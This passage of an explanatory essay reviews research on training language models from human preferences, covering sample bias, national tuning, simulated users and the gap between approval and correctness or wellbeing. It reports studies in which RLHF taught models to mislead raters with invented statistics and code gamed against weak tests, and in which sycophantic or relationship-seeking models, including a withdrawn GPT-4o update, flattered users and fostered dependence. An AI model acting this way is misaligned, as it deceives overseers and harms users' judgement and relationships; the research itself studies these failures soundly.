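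The researchers tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one comparison per person and checked the results against ratings they had held back. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture. But they simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the test couldn't show whether real choices follow the pattern the theory assumes.

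### Can ratings and bids measure intensity?

Asking people how much they like each answer, then averaging their ratings, would solve the problem if the ratings accurately measured benefit. In the opening example, accurate ratings would have fallen on average. In PRISM-X, the pooled model beat plain Llama on both ratings and subscription bids. The ratings are therefore evidence that a mildly pleased majority wasn't outvoting a badly served minority.

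Average wins aren't conclusive. A habit of scoring everything high cancels out when each person rates every model, but differences in range don't. Someone who spreads their scores from 10 to 90 has four times as much influence on the average as someone who keeps them between 40 and 60, even if both care equally.

Bids use a common unit, but a dollar a week matters less to a lawyer in London than to a student in Johannesburg. Bids also couldn't go below zero. Suppose everyone would pay $2 for the old model, 60 people in 100 would pay $3 for the new one, and the other 40 would have to be paid $1 to use it. The new model's average value is $1.40, 60 cents less than the old model's. But the 40 people can only bid zero, so the new model's average bid is $1.80, and the measured loss is 20 cents instead of 60.

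People might also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences even when they only choose between answers, and scores make exaggeration easier. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because some of the people who hold them may want something harmful.

Finally, ratings miss losses that people don't notice. A student who never hears about the Pell Grant has no reason to give the chatbot a low score.

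### Who casts the votes

An average also depends on who is in the sample. Of the 1,500 people who took part in PRISM, 530 (35%) came back for PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues report that the returning participants were similar to the original group in age, gender, ethnicity, education and region. They could still differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy talking to chatbots. By the second study, 32% of them used language models every day, and only 2% had never used one.

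Every rater had also been an annotator. One person's choices are a tiny part of the pooled data, so this probably gave the pooled model little direct advantage. But the test doesn't show whether people who supplied no training data would also prefer the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that such people did prefer InstructGPT.

PRISM-X participants were born in 52 countries but lived in only 32, and 47% of them lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Twenty of the birth countries had only one participant each. Nobody reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan or Nigeria, which are five of the world's six most populous countries.

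Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this works only if the sample contains enough of them. Only three PRISM-X participants were born in India, too few for any weighting to produce a reliable estimate of what Indians prefer. The PRISM-X result is good evidence about these paid online participants but weaker evidence about the world's users.

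PLURAL had more raters in each of its countries, but they weren't typical of those countries either. Its comparisons had 176 raters in all, of whom 130 were men and 96 were under 30. The raters in India were especially young, with 52 of 68 under 30, compared with 3 of 33 in Japan. Partly to offset this skew, Agarwal and colleagues asked about values commonly held in the country, since a young man can know that his neighbours are more traditional than he is. But a 25-year-old's idea of what most Indians value may still come largely from people of the same age, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reduces the bias without eliminating it.

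A larger sample lets researchers examine groups separately. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard based on 23,404 participants recruited through Prolific, who compared 28 models. The researchers divided recruitment into 22 demographic groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. All participants were in the United Kingdom or the United States, so HUMAINE can show differences between Labour and Reform UK voters, for example, but not between Britain and Brazil.

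*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses HUMAINE's votes to study such differences. In its breakdown by ethnicity, the largest of four groups cast 14,266 votes and the smallest cast 1,392, or 6% of the total. If the smallest group went from splitting evenly between two models to unanimously rejecting one, that model's overall win rate would fall by only 3 points, so it could keep its place in the ranking.

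Groups of voters disagree about which model is better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses LMArena votes to calculate how likely two groups are to favour opposite models in the same pair, and reports substantial differences between groups. When two groups disagree about a pair, a single ranking can match only one of them, and an average of all the votes favours the group that voted more.

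### Why personalisation added so little

In PRISM-X, the personalised model, tuned to each person, would win only about 52.8% of votes against the pooled model, tuned to everybody. If people want different things, the personalised model should win clearly. There are at least three possible explanations for the narrow margin.

People's tastes may be largely shared, with most people liking specific, helpful answers. Kirk and colleagues note that training on contradictory preferences might have produced a model that suited nobody, but it didn't. Some differences may also be missing from the sample, because a panel dominated by a few countries will contain less disagreement than the world does.

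The data about each person may also have been too limited, with a median of only 19 comparisons. The data were about two years old, though this probably mattered less. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

The third possibility is that the method was weak. The personalised model had to compress each person's preferences into ten artificial words, and better methods may learn more about those preferences from the same choices. PRISM-X can't settle this, because its only other form of personalisation, the prompted model, lost even to plain Llama.

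Further experiments could separate these explanations. If the problem is too little data, collecting 200 comparisons per person should widen the gap. If the problem is the method, a better one should widen the gap with the existing data. If tastes are shared, neither change would help much. Researchers could also give some participants a model with somebody else's artificial words. If Ana liked the answers tailored to Ben as much as her own, the personalised model's small lead would not come from tailoring answers to her preferences.

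A small average gap can also hide a large benefit for a few people. If 90% of participants were indifferent between the two models and the other 10% picked the personalised one 78% of the time, the overall win rate would be

$$0.90 \times 50\% + 0.10 \times 78\% = 52.8\%$$

That is the same as the estimate from PRISM-X. People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalisation, but an average over everyone gives them little weight.

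In 2023, 42% of participants asked for personalised guidance when describing ideal AI behaviour, and two years later 50% did. They were also much more comfortable with being asked for their preferences than with having them inferred from things like their chat history or psychological traits.

### Five countries, nearly one model

Training a separate model for each country is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person, but the models may come out almost the same. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues compared profiles on the nine cultural dimensions in GLOBE, each scored from 1 to 7, and defined the distance between two profiles as their average difference across the nine dimensions. The five countries were on average 0.494 points apart, but the five tuned models were only 0.089 points apart, about 18% of the distance between the countries.

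The training method was partly responsible. When the researchers trained models to imitate the preferred answers instead of using DPO, the models kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The PLURAL data must therefore contain more information about national differences than DPO extracted.

The models also remained far from the countries they were meant to represent. Training on the full Indian data reduced the average distance to India's profile from 1.304 to 0.943. But 0.943 is nearly twice the average distance between two of the countries, so by this measure the Indian model was further from India than India typically is from Japan or Brazil. Some of that distance may come from the measure, which compares a language model's scores for chatbot answers with a survey of managers. Even so, Indian raters who voted for the tuned model were choosing the closer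 of two models that may both have been far from typical of India.

Closing the remaining distance wouldn't necessarily be good for users. In one PLURAL dilemma, a person wonders whether to apply for a senior job when it means competing with colleagues. One answer advises applying, and the other advises holding back to protect relationships at work. If a model learned that the second answer is more typical of Japan and gave it to every Japanese user, those who want to compete would get advice that suits an average they don't share. One Japanese rater wrote that the country as a whole emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

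Agarwal and colleagues recognise that a model risks stereotyping people if it defaults to the national average, and erasing real cultural differences if it ignores national tendencies. They don't propose a rule for how far a model should follow those tendencies.

Agarwal and colleagues could usually identify someone's country from their survey answers, while Zhang and colleagues found that country was a weak predictor of a person's position on two broad scales of values. These findings can both be true, because many small differences can add up to identify a country even if none of them helps much in predicting what a particular person wants. This is a good reason for a model to know about national customs, but not to assume that a user follows them.

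PLURAL's blind test can't distinguish representation from stereotyping, because raters choose which answer is more typical of the country, and a stereotyped answer can do very well by that standard. Asking raters which answer they would want themselves would be a better check, and asking people who disagree with their country's majority would be better still.

Some national tendencies also conflict with a developer's other aims. The tuned models changed little on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the base model's safety training may have limited the change, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. Raters might correctly judge such an answer typical, but a developer could still have good reasons not to provide it.

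### Can simulated users fill the gaps?

A researcher with no participants in India could cheaply simulate a thousand with a language model. Kirk and colleagues tested how well this works by having GPT-4o imitate the people in PRISM-X. They gave it each person's demographic details, description of how an AI should behave, and account of their own values. In one version of the test, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

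| | Picked the person's favourite model | Agreed with the person on the order of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Simulator, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Simulator, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The last row shows how well people's ratings matched their own rankings. This is a high standard for the simulator, because people gave both with the same conversations in mind. If they had repeated the task a week later, they would probably have been less consistent, which would have narrowed the gap between their results and the simulator's.

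The simulator that held its own conversations looks even weaker when compared with the simplest possible guess. The personalised model was the most popular, and the estimates from PRISM-X imply that people ranked it first about 31–33% of the time. Guessing that model every time, without knowing anything about the participants, would have been about as accurate as the simulator.

The simulator did much better on averages. Model strengths estimated from simulated rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with those estimated from human rankings. But a high correlation isn't very hard to get with only four models, two of which were clearly ahead. The simulator that was given the human conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the small difference that the experiment was designed to measure.

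An average can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong, because errors can cancel out. For example, after its own conversations, the simulator ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias didn't favour any model overall, but it made many individual rankings wrong.

The simulated users also tended towards general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the United Kingdom. Simulated users were far more alike than real people were, especially when the topic was emotional wellbeing, so a thousand of them would add many votes to a test but much less variety than a thousand real people would.

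Kirk and colleagues used a fairly simple simulator and note that newer methods are more advanced. Researchers would have to compare a simulator with real members of a missing group before relying on it to represent that group, and they can't make that comparison for residents of India using a panel that has none.

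## Preferred answers and correct answers

Even a panel that matched the world's users perfectly could reward only what its members noticed. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drug interactions and gets 60 right. The raters aren't pharmacists. They approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the model's approval rate is

$$\text{Approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f = 0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 70\%$$

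Here $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $a$ is how often raters approve a correct answer, and $f$ is how often they approve a wrong one.

Approval could rise to 80% because the model now gets 80 questions right. It could also rise that far with the model still at 60, if its mistakes become convincing enough that raters approve 65% of them. You can't tell from the raters' verdicts which happened.

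It is often easier to make a model's mistakes more convincing than to correct them. A record of which answer someone approved contains very little information about pharmacology, so a model that lacks the facts will struggle to learn them from it. It can more easily learn to sound certain and to quote a figure.

How much this matters depends on how hard the answer is to check. A patient can't tell from reading an answer whether two drugs interact. Long code may work on the inputs someone tries and fail on others, and bad legal advice may look fine until a deadline passes. For tone, format and taste, such as whether a wedding toast is too stiff, the rater's own reaction is most of the evidence. Many answers mix the two. For example, a user can judge whether a reply about stress is kind, but not whether its advice about a sleeping pill is correct.

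Approval and accuracy can also rise together. On tasks where annotators could check the output against a source text, InstructGPT made up facts roughly half as often as GPT-3.

### Imitating the style of a better model

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained similar models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers blind with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated around 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

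The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about things found in Wikipedia. These are the percentages of answers that matched the answer key:

| Model | No imitation training | Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
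| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Training the models to imitate ChatGPT in general made them less accurate, while the share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One model's explanation of a machine learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

Still, the raters were partly responding to a real improvement, because the original LLaMA models often failed to follow instructions and the imitation models stayed on task. The ratings and the accuracy scores also came from different prompts, so they can't show that people approved particular wrong answers. The imitation models had also learned from another model's text, not from anyone's preferences.

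### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both approval and correctness for the same answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers first trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program.

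They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which version of the model had written each answer. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
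|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. In the middle row, the raters chose wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

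*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, gives the change in correctness for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes as −1.8 points. We can use this figure to work out where the extra approval came from. Raters can err by approving wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. The error rate is the sum of these two errors, and approval minus correctness is the first minus the second. The sum rose by 7.4 points. Approval rose by 9.4 and correctness fell by 1.8, so the difference rose by 11.2. Approvals of wrong answers therefore rose by 9.3 points (half of 11.2 + 7.4), which is nearly the whole gain in approval.

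Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The raters earned more for correct verdicts, and they put at least as much effort into judging the model after RLHF as before. The programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less when it was wrong, which means the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

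The raters' comments help explain how the trained models misled them. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs also became harder to read, so people relied on their own simple tests. One incorrect program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program was also incorrect, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the first test a rater tried.

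PRISM-X differs from Wen and colleagues' study in what it asked people and how it trained its models, and both affect how far this carries over. Wen and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct and paid them to find out. Participants in PRISM-X only had to say which answer they liked, so they had less reason to check and could more easily miss an error. However, the PRISM-X models probably had less chance to learn convincing errors in the first place. In Wen and colleagues' version of RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers and learns from the ones that score well, so it can come across convincing errors that nobody wrote, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of answers.

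The size of the effect may also differ in stronger models. If a model is right 95% of the time and raters approve 90% of its mistakes, only 4.5% of its answers are both wrong and approved, so an approved answer is probably correct. But because the raters catch only one mistake in ten, their approval rate for this model would barely differ from their rate for one that is right 93% of the time.

### Accuracy in PRISM and PRISM-X

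The people who supplied PRISM's preferences cared about accuracy. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read all 1,500 annotators' descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Many annotators also wanted a model to admit uncertainty. Yet in HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost votes. Different people supplied the two datasets, but the same person could plausibly ask for honesty about uncertainty and then pick the answer that sounded sure.

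Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, allowing up to 30 minutes for each claim. If they found no reputable source in that time, they treated the claim as probably unsubstantiated. An annotator choosing between answers is unlikely to check so thoroughly, and choosing the less accurate answer trains the model to make that answer more likely.

None of the main measures in PRISM-X scored whether an answer was correct. Kirk and colleagues found a strong link between specificity and higher ratings, but specific content, such as an invented statistic, can be false. If fine-tuning taught an 8-billion-parameter model to give more details without teaching it more facts, some of the extra details may be wrong, and nobody can tell from the ratings.

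### Lay readers and experts

Expert raters might notice what other people miss. A blind test of literary writing shows how far the two groups can differ. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models for passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The judges were 28 people trained in graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, rather than on preference data, and repeated the test.

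| Share choosing the AI passage over the human one | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, before fine-tuning | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, before fine-tuning | 27% | 57% |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |

The first two rows are converted from the published odds ratios, which for quality were 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This counts any advantage twice, so the head-to-head odds are the square root of the ratio. The same conversion reproduces the published percentages after fine-tuning. The first two rows combine three models. For ChatGPT alone, the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula reports the trained writers' preference on quality as 19% before fine-tuning.

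A developer who asked only general readers before fine-tuning would have concluded that the AI wrote better than the professionals. The trained writers strongly disagreed, and their judgements were much more consistent with one another. Their agreement on quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike the general readers, they marked down passages that software could recognise as AI-written, and clichés explained part of that penalty.

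Literary quality has no correct answer to check against, so the trained writers' disagreement with general readers doesn't show that the general readers were mistaken. People who took similar courses may just share a taste. An expert's disagreement would be much stronger evidence of a mistake on a question about drug doses, which has a factual answer. The writers changed their minds after the model was fine-tuned, but this doesn't show that it learned to fool experts, since it had learned from good prose and may have written better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, reports that many of the writers, on learning what they had preferred, said the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it.

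### More time, better tools and expert raters

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their results don't show how much another ten minutes would help. It would probably help somewhat, since the answer key for the reading task came from people who had no time limit. But one of the two reading models had learned from evaluators who also had no time limit, and it still misled raters who had one.

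Tools help only if they find errors that people wouldn't look for. The student programmers could run the code and write any test they liked, but they mostly wrote simple ones. Wen and colleagues list stronger aids, such as automatically generated tests, critiques by a second model and debates between models, and note that most studies hadn't tested them on misleading errors. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A method of this kind had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

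Gudibande and colleagues recommend domain experts and harder prompts. Relying on experts is a problem for diverse preference data because a panel of doctors doesn't represent patients in 75 countries. Developers can use both groups if they ask them different questions, instead of asking for a single vote on the better answer, which mixes several judgements. Doctors can say whether the advice about a sleeping pill is right, and patients can say whether they understood it and whether it suited their circumstances.

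### What a separate accuracy test covers

An easier approach is to run a standard exam before and after fine-tuning. Agarwal and colleagues did this for PLURAL with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. Llama scored 63.2% before training and 63.7% after. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the result is good evidence that the training didn't damage the model's general knowledge.

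They ran this check on the Brazilian model only, so the other four could have changed differently. The exam's format is a bigger limitation, because choosing from four options tests whether the model can recognise the right answer, not whether it invents a figure in a free answer, admits that it doesn't know, or corrects a user who has the facts wrong. A model could keep its MMLU score while its mistakes in conversation became more convincing, the change Wen and colleagues found. PLURAL's design may reduce that risk, because the instructions asked for both answers in each pair to be convincing, so training would have done little to reward the more persuasive one.

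Users may also miss the correction in a correct answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment in which English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements and saw language models' responses to them. Some responses objected only indirectly, or mixed the objection with affirmation. Most forms of objection didn't reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. A fact-checker could pass such a response because it contains the correction, while the user could still believe the false statement.

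The most direct check would be to verify answers from the blind test itself, so that each answer had both a vote and an accuracy score. At Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's limit of 30 minutes per claim, checking one claim in each of 400 answers could take 200 hours. With 200 answers from each of two models and errors in about 30% of them, the margin of error on the difference in error rates would still be around 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy but not a minor one.

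## Short-term preference and the user's longer-term interests

A person can sincerely choose an accurate answer and still be worse off for it. Suppose Maya has argued with her sister and asks two models what to do. One replies that she had every right to walk out. The other agrees that her sister was rude, then asks what her sister might have been upset about. Maya understands both answers and prefers the first.

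Maya's choice could go against her interests in three ways. The effect may come long after the vote, for example if the sisters still aren't speaking at Christmas. She may want something she wouldn't endorse on reflection, like someone who has resolved to stop seeking reassurance but asks for it again. Using the model may also change what she wants. After a month of answers that take her side, the second kind of answer may strike her as cold, and she may vote against it even more firmly.

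PRISM-X participants judged the models after a few minutes of conversation, and the researchers measured no later outcome, so the votes can't show longer-term effects. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on such judgements may deepen emotional dependency and narrow the range of perspectives people encounter, but they add that their experiment "does not speak to these downstream effects directly". They infer the risk because fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, and other experiments link those traits to harm. The inference depends on the quality of those other experiments and on whether the models they tested resemble the ones in PRISM-X.

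### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much people liked an answer and how it affected their intentions. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat.

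These are the estimated effects of the sycophantic version, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far "in the right" people felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
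| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. When they drafted a message to the other person, 75% of those who received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from the disapproving model making people contrite, rather than from the sycophantic one making them stubborn. They explain that a neutral baseline is hard to create because people often took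 neutral replies as approval.

It's also unclear whether less willingness to apologise was always a bad outcome. The researchers asked live-chat participants for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been in the wrong. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and a model that called their conduct morally unacceptable would have given them the worse advice. The imagined disputes mostly avoid this problem because the forum had reached a verdict, but participants had no real relationship at stake in them.

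The whole live-chat session took about 20 minutes, and the researchers asked participants about their intentions straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show how many people later apologised or whether their relationships recovered.

Rewriting the replies in a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human had no significant effect on those outcomes either, although people trusted the AI less and rated its answers lower. These results suggest that the harm came from the content of the advice, not its friendliness. But the researchers changed the tone while keeping the content the same, and preference fine-tuning can change both at once.

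Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". If Maya believes she is getting an impartial opinion when the model would have taken anybody's side, her choice is sincere but not fully informed.

### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested relationship-seeking, the other trait of concern in PRISM-X, over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. Each talked to one version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

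The researchers controlled the trait with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking. At each step, they changed the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets the dose. They used five doses between −1, which made the model cold and formal, and +1, which made it intensely sociable. At 0, the model behaved as usual. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either emotional or political topics, and to have a model with or without memory of earlier chats.

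This table compares everyone who had a positive dose with everyone who had a negative one:

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
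| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations, not significant |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The advantage in engagingness faded. It started at about 11 points. The relationship-seeking models then lost 0.17 points per session while the relationship-avoiding models gained 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points each time. By the twentieth session it was

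$$11 - 19 \times 0.36 \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

A test on the first day would have overstated the month's average advantage by about half. If the gap had kept closing at the same pace, it would have disappeared in the seventh week, but the study ended before then and the decline might have levelled off.

Attachment, however, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. The researchers interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimate one extra case for every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking models rather than relationship-avoiding ones.

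That 23% is a pattern in questionnaire answers over four weeks, not a diagnosis. In the most common pattern, at 45%, liking and wanting rose together. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and may partly be a reaction to that. The study also included a behavioural measure of attachment, based on whether participants took the time to say goodbye to the model. Overall, 44% did, but the rate didn't differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

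The null results for health are fairly precise. The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a month of brief daily chats with the friendlier models neither helped nor harmed people much on average. That doesn't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, or to people who talk to a model for hours a day. For most participants, the downside seems to have been wasted time and a stronger wish for more such chats.

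People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the model only once, the politics group did better and the emotional group did about the same. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

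The steering trial may also explain why the pooled model in PRISM-X felt personalised even though it had no information about the user. Users may feel that a model knows them simply because it sounds like a friend. In the trial, participants whose models had no memory still rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points higher for personalisation.

How much of this carries over to the fine-tuned models depends on the dose of relationship-seeking. Preference fine-tuning in PRISM-X raised relationship-seeking by 0.63 points on a 10-point scale, whereas the trial compared models that the researchers had pushed hard in opposite directions. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on a similar scale and found that relationship-seeking had risen by 0.95 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, fine-tuning on PRISM added about as much as eight months of that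 rise. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and the typical 2025 model was at 0.28, so a small increase from there could make a model both more appealing and more likely to foster attachment.

### When a more engaging design did no worse

A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that whatever engages people is bad for them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

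People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet after adjusting for time spent, they ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences were small, with a coefficient for loneliness of −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the advantages of voice shrank with heavier use. The type of voice also affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time can distort a comparison that random assignment had made fair.

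Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on the chatbot. In the steering trial, emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the AI. The two trials used different comparison topics and questionnaires, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to say that personal conversations with a chatbot generally increase dependence.

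Most worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores on each measure. But nobody was assigned to use it more, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone going through a divorce that month, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more because of the divorce.

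Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the season was responsible.

### An update that passed its user tests

These trials used models that researchers had modified for the purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model to the public after a favourable preference test and withdrew it within days.

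OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers combined several changes to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

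Before a release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it. The users who tried this update seemed to like it, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update based on the users' response.

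OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

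This is good evidence that real users in a test can favour a model that its developer soon considers a mistake. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the harm, since OpenAI published neither the margin in the user tests nor any measure of what happened to people afterwards. It also doesn't show that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the problem, because OpenAI released several changes at once.

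User feedback was also one reason OpenAI reversed the decision. People can notice problems over a weekend that they miss in a quick comparison, so their feedback can still be useful if developers wait for it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

### What approval in everyday use can't show

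In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used automated tools to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. In Maya's case, a model might declare her sister "toxic" and write a message ending the relationship, which Maya then sends unchanged.

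Severe disempowerment potential was rare, and even the most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

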